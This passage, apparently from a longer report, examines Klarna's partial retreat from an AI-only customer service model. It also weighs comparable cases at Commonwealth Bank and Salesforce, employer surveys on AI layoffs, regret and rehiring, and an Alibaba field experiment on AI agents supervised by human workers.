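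The best-supported explanation is that Klarna underinvested in the human part of its customer service. Siemiatkowski's comments about human support and outsourced agents suggest this, as does his decision to keep the assistant and change who the human agents were. The timing also fits, since Fintech Takes found that Klarna's customer service and operations costs were already falling quickly in 2023, before the assistant launched. The main weakness is that this explanation comes largely from Siemiatkowski, who had a reason to blame outsourced agents instead of the technology because he was preparing to sell shares in an "AI-first" company.

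Klarna is therefore a better warning against cutting human support too far than against adopting AI too early. But the two are connected, because when AI handles the easy questions, human agents get a larger share of hard ones and need more skill and product knowledge. A company that automates may have to spend more on each remaining agent just when it expects to save money.

### How researchers have used the case

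Two papers from 2026 use Klarna's reversal as evidence for broader theories. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya et al., 2026), a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, sorts the effects of AI on jobs into seven pathways. One is the "rollback", in which a company automates aggressively and then retreats because quality has fallen. The paper's example is a "Klarna-style reversal", which it attributes to "quality collapse on complex cases".

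For its account of Klarna, the paper cites the company's press release, the Bloomberg interview and an article in The Independent. It attributes the figure of 700 to Klarna and describes its examples as illustrative. But "collapse" is much stronger than anything Siemiatkowski said, and the press release put customer satisfaction with the assistant on par with human agents. The paper also says that the lesson "generalises directly" to Indian outsourcing and financial companies, although the rollback is the only pathway in its summary table without an Indian example. A rollback may still be a useful category, but Klarna is an awkward model for it because the assistant kept its share of the work.

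In *Context Engineering*, a paper on how to design AI agents, Vishnyakova (2026) argues that Klarna's assistant "likely" lacked enough information about customers' histories and Klarna's policies. Vishnyakova, who directs a research centre at HSE University in Moscow, adds that nobody had built into the assistant how Klarna wanted to balance savings against customer loyalty. As a result, she writes, it pursued low costs at the expense of customer relationships.

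She cites press coverage and Leggett's criticism, and does not report having had access to Klarna's system. Her account is also inconsistent. She first says the assistant probably lacked information, but later writes that it "had data" and lacked only a corporate goal. She also says its responses "destroyed" customer relationships, but Klarna's active users grew by 32% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Her point about goals is closer to what Siemiatkowski said, but he was describing how Klarna had organised its customer service. If managers gave too much weight to cost, better instructions for the chatbot would not have fixed the problem.

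### What flexible shifts mean for the agents

Rehiring human agents does not necessarily restore the earlier jobs. Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* ("Over half of the bosses who got carried away with AI layoffs regret it", 2026) argues that Klarna's ride-hailing-style staffing model lowered the terms of employment. Gizmodo's *Klarna Hiring Back Human Help After Going All-In on AI* notes that the structure "presents its own concerns".

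If the 400 kronor Klarna offers freelancers is an hourly rate, a 40-hour week would pay 16,000 kronor, or about $1,650, before tax, which may be more per hour than many outsourced agents earn. But freelancers usually have to cover their own holidays, sick leave and pension, and there is no indication that Klarna guarantees them a minimum number of hours. The work may suit a student or a customer who wants extra money, but it is a poor substitute for a full-time job with a supplier or for the jobs Klarna itself offered until 2023.

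Outsourced agents could also lose work if the scheme grows and replaces them as planned, but they would lose it to other people rather than to a machine. The number of agents could even rise without any increase in work, because it takes 2,800 people working ten hours a week to do the work of 700 full-time agents.

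## Other firms, employer surveys and labour-market data

Articles about companies that regret automating rarely mention Klarna alone. In 2025 the Australian technology news site Information Age wrote that Klarna had rehired some of its customer service staff, and that IBM had rehired people after replacing much of its human resources division with AI. There is no sign that Klarna took back former agents, and the article gives no figures for IBM. The article's main subject, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, did do roughly what people often say Klarna did.

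### Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs and have an AI "voice bot" do the work. According to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*, the bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the case to a workplace tribunal. Within weeks the bank told Information Age that it had made an "error" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the 45 people choose between keeping their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank and taking redundancy.

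Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 330 hours, or a week's work for about nine full-time people. Calls would have to last about 50 minutes each for the bot to free up 45 agents. So the bot may have worked as the bank claimed, and the bank may have cut too many jobs.

The Commonwealth Bank case is a much closer match than Klarna to the story of a company that dismisses people because of AI and then takes them back. The workers were the bank's own employees, the bank linked their jobs to a specific AI system, and it reversed the job cuts for the same people. Direct employment also made the decision easier to challenge. Klarna's agents worked for suppliers, so when the AI assistant took over some of their work, Klarna had no redundancies for a union to contest. But the Commonwealth Bank case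 involved only 45 jobs, about 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact centre staff.

Salesforce, an American business software company, made a far larger cut and appears to have kept it. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in August 2025 that the company had reduced its customer support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, and he credited AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Customer Experience Dive was still citing the reduction that December, when the research and advisory company Gartner published a survey on the subject.

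If AI explains most of the reduction, Salesforce is stronger evidence of displacement than Klarna, because these 4,000 jobs were on the company's own payroll. But Benioff has a motive to credit AI, as Siemiatkowski did. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* points out that Benioff attributed layoffs to Salesforce's own AI products. The totals also do not show how many of the 4,000 people Salesforce dismissed, how many it moved to other work and how many left by choice.

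Other companies deny that AI was involved in their job cuts. When the telecoms company Telstra announced more than 500 job cuts in Australia, it said its growing use of AI was not the reason, Information Age reported.

### Orgvue's "55% regret" figure

Surveys cover companies that never make the news, and managers can answer them anonymously. In February and March 2025, the research firm Vitreous World surveyed 1,163 senior business leaders in eight countries for Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software. Of these leaders, 39% said they had made people redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group admitted making wrong decisions about those redundancies. The title of Orgvue's press release, *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), omits that the figure covers only this group.

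Take 1,000 companies like those in the survey:

- 610 made nobody redundant because of AI.
- 390 did make people redundant because of AI.
- 215 of those 390 (55%) say they made wrong decisions about it.

So about 21% of all the companies have regrets, not 55%. That is still a large share, but it is a share of companies, not jobs. A company that dismissed 1,000 people and regrets losing ten counts the same as one that regrets the whole plan.

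It is also unclear what the leaders regret. Orgvue wrote in its press release that they "made wrong decisions about those redundancies", but in the summary of its full report, *Human-first, machine enhanced* (2025), that they "made the wrong decision in making those redundancies". A leader who dismissed the wrong people, or handled the dismissals badly, could agree with the first statement and reject the second. Orgvue does not give the wording of the survey question, so the result is weak evidence on whether AI could do the work.

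The survey has other limits as a comparison for Klarna. The leaders worked in departments such as finance, IT, human resources and marketing, all at companies with more than 500 employees and most at companies with more than 2,000. Regret also varied by country, from 62% of those who had made cuts in the United States to 43% in Canada, where the figure comes from only about 65 people. The full report also contains careless errors, such as giving the share of American companies that made people redundant because of AI as both 46% and 48%.

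The next edition, Orgvue's *Human-first, machine enhanced* (2026), has no new figure for redundancies or regret. It reports that 35% of AI projects had failed and another 43% were still pilots. In its commentary, Orgvue blames the high-profile failures of recent years on "poor or absent workforce design" rather than the technology. That may be right, and it resembles the best explanation of what went wrong at Klarna, but Orgvue has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells workforce design software.

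According to TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, Forrester also reports that 55% of employers regret laying workers off for AI. TNW gives no sample, date or question, and the figure does not appear in Forrester's public summary of its predictions for 2026. The match with Orgvue's figure may be a coincidence, or both figures may come from the same survey.

### How many companies have rehired

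Rehiring is a better test than regret because it is an action. Three polls cover it. Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026) describes one. TechSpot summarised the results of another, by the recruitment company Robert Half. HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports the third, by Careerminds, which sells support services for laid-off workers.

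| Poll | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orgvue, September 2025 | 300 human resources managers in the US | 32% of organisations that cut jobs on the promise of AI savings had to rehire |
| Robert Half | 2,000 hiring managers | About 29% of companies had rehired for the same roles they had cut |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the past year | 68% of organisations with AI-led layoffs had refilled at least a quarter of the roles |

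The results range from under a third to over two-thirds, so no single one is reliable as the rate of rehiring. Part of the difference probably comes from who answered, since Careerminds questioned only people who had recently made layoffs. All three companies also sell to employers who are changing their workforce, and Robert Half earns money when those employers recruit.

The reasons managers gave Robert Half are more useful. About 40% said AI could not replace institutional knowledge, and 38% said they had underestimated how much human quality control they would need. These answers suggest that AI did some of the work and that employers had misjudged the rest. TechSpot also cites records covering 2.4 million workers at 142 companies, which show a steady rise in rehiring. These records do not rely on people's memories, but they do not show whether AI had anything to do with a worker's departure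 or return.

### Gartner's surveys of customer service managers

Gartner's surveys are closer to Klarna's situation because their respondents manage customer service. Gartner (2025) reported that, of 321 managers surveyed in autumn 2025, 20% had reduced the number of agents because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and were serving more customers.

A newer Gartner survey of 275 managers produced almost the same result, with 21% reporting cuts because of AI. *Bien que l'on s'attende à ce que l'IA entraîne une réduction* ("Although AI is expected to lead to a reduction"), on the French technology site Developpez.com, dates the survey to July and August 2026. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the companies that made cuts reduced their workforce by an average of 16.7%. If all the companies were the same size, that would be a loss of about 3.5% of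 agents overall.

Both surveys suggest that most customer service departments have not cut agents because of AI. But Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025) reported that more than 80% of organisations in the 2025 survey expected to have fewer agents within 18 months, through attrition, hiring pauses or layoffs. Using the same survey, Gartner (2026) reported that 63% of managers were shrinking their teams gradually through attrition and that 31% had made or were planning AI-related layoffs by the end of March 2027. The 63% probably includes plans too, since 63% and the 55% whose staffing was stable add up to more than 100%.

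By summer 2026, more than half of the 18 months had passed and the share of managers reporting AI-related cuts had hardly changed. Managers may have overestimated how quickly AI would reduce their need for agents, or they may not describe leaving a post empty as a cut made "due to AI". A manager at Klarna, which bought less work from suppliers but had no agents of its own to cut, could reasonably have answered yes or no.

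### Forecasts of rehiring

Gartner and Forrester have also published forecasts about rehiring, which are easy to confuse with their survey results:

- In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that half of the organisations expecting to shrink their customer service workforce significantly would abandon those plans by 2027.
- In late 2025, Forrester's *Predictions 2026* predicted that employers would quietly reverse half of the layoffs they had attributed to AI, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages.
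- In February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles.
- In October 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that employers would rehire 30% of the employees they had dismissed and replaced with AI by 2029, often at a higher cost.

If a fifth of customer service departments have cut agents because of AI and half of those rehire, only one in ten of all departments will have rehired. The October forecast also implies that 70% of the people replaced by AI will not get their jobs back, so it supports the claim that AI displaces workers at least as much as the claim that companies automate too early. Klarna could count as a rehiring company under the February forecast, because it partly attributed its smaller headcount to AI and then recruited people for similar work. It would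 not count towards the October figure, which measures dismissed employees who return.

Gartner expects rehiring to cost employers more, while Forrester expects the returning jobs to pay less. Both could be right, since recruiting and training are expensive even when wages are low. Forrester's prediction is closer to the concern about Klarna's flexible shifts. In a passage quoted by ITPro, Forrester predicted that employers would hire low-cost "ghost workers" because AI was not ready. Its example was Amazon's checkout-free shops, where remote workers in India did much of the work.

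Forrester and Gartner both sell advice to managers who are deciding how far to automate, and only clients can read Forrester's full predictions. A forecast that companies will make expensive mistakes without better planning also helps advertise that advice, though this is not a reason to dismiss the forecasts.

### The Alibaba experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment involving 647 customer service workers on Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. Unlike surveys, the experiment can show, at least for one system, whether customers get worse service from AI than from a person with the same question. The workers were remote gig workers paid per chat, an arrangement similar to the one Klarna is now building.

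In August 2024 Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard questions. These workers could take over a chat at any time, and an algorithm alerted them when the AI was having trouble or the customer was getting frustrated. They still answered all other questions themselves. The remaining 345 workers handled everything without the AI agent. The researchers compared the two groups over 17 days, using the two weeks before as a baseline. The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 5.8% were standard questions that the AI could handle.

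| | Length of chat | Customer rating (out of 5) | Repeat contact within a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions AI could take on | 16.8% shorter | 0.412 lower | No significant change |
| All other questions | 1.8% shorter | 0.091 higher | No significant change |
| All chats | 3.2% shorter | No significant change | No significant change |

Customers with standard questions got faster answers and were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but they rated the service lower. This was true even in the 35% of AI-handled chats that the AI finished without help. These chats were 64.6% shorter than similar chats handled by people and were rated 0.858 points lower, with no significant difference in repeat contacts. Wang and colleagues think the lower ratings are probably due to the AI's communication style rather than a failure to solve the problem.

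Human help worked well when a question was too difficult for the AI. These chats took 19.1% longer than similar ones handled by people from the start, but ratings did not fall. When the algorithm transferred a chat to a worker because the customer was frustrated, the chat took 40.8% longer, ratings fell by 0.928 points and more customers came back. Workers also put less effort into these chats, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. If Klarna's assistant passes customers to a person only after they are frustrated, hiring better agents may not fully solve the problem.

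The experiment gives some support to both readings of Klarna. AI could take over routine work without leaving more problems unsolved, as Klarna claimed. But the fall in ratings shows that customers can think worse of the service even when AI resolves their questions. The average rating for all chats did not show this fall because the AI handled so few of them. Klarna's assistant handles two-thirds of the company's chats, so a fall of the same size would probably have shown up in its average. Klarna's steady scores, if accurate, therefore suggest that its assistant did better than Alibaba's.

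There are several reasons not to apply the numbers directly to Klarna. The AI agent dates from 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. Customers rated only 17% of the chats. The comparisons by type of handover rely on matching similar chats, which is weaker than random assignment. One of the five authors works for Alibaba. The researchers measured chats, not employment, so they cannot say whether Alibaba later needed fewer workers.

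### Layoffs across the economy

Layoff counts measure job losses, but working out how many were due to AI usually means relying on employers' explanations. TechSpot reported that generative AI was blamed for hundreds of thousands of layoffs in a single year.

There are good reasons to think such figures overstate AI's role. Forrester says that when clients ask how to replace staff with AI, nine times out of ten they have no tested system ready to do the work. Forrester's *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* uses the term "AI washing" for companies blaming AI for cuts they are making for financial reasons. In the Orgvue poll of human resources managers, 43% gave economic conditions as the main reason for redundancies and 31% gave restructuring. Gartner analysts have reached a similar view, and one told Fortune that AI-related layoffs looked like "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small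 amounts" (Angelo, 2026).

But counts of announced layoffs also miss some of the displacement AI causes. They leave out jobs that go unfilled when people resign and cuts in the work companies buy from suppliers. Klarna made both kinds of cuts, so an economy with many companies like it could lose a lot of jobs to AI while layoff figures stayed low.

Customer service is a poor guide to how AI will affect jobs across the economy. Forrester forecasts that AI and automation will eliminate 6.1% of US jobs, or 10.4 million, by 2030. It lists customer service representatives among the workers under the most pressure from AI, along with software developers and junior staff. Even if Klarna's assistant did everything the company claimed, a similar system could probably take over less of the work in many other occupations.
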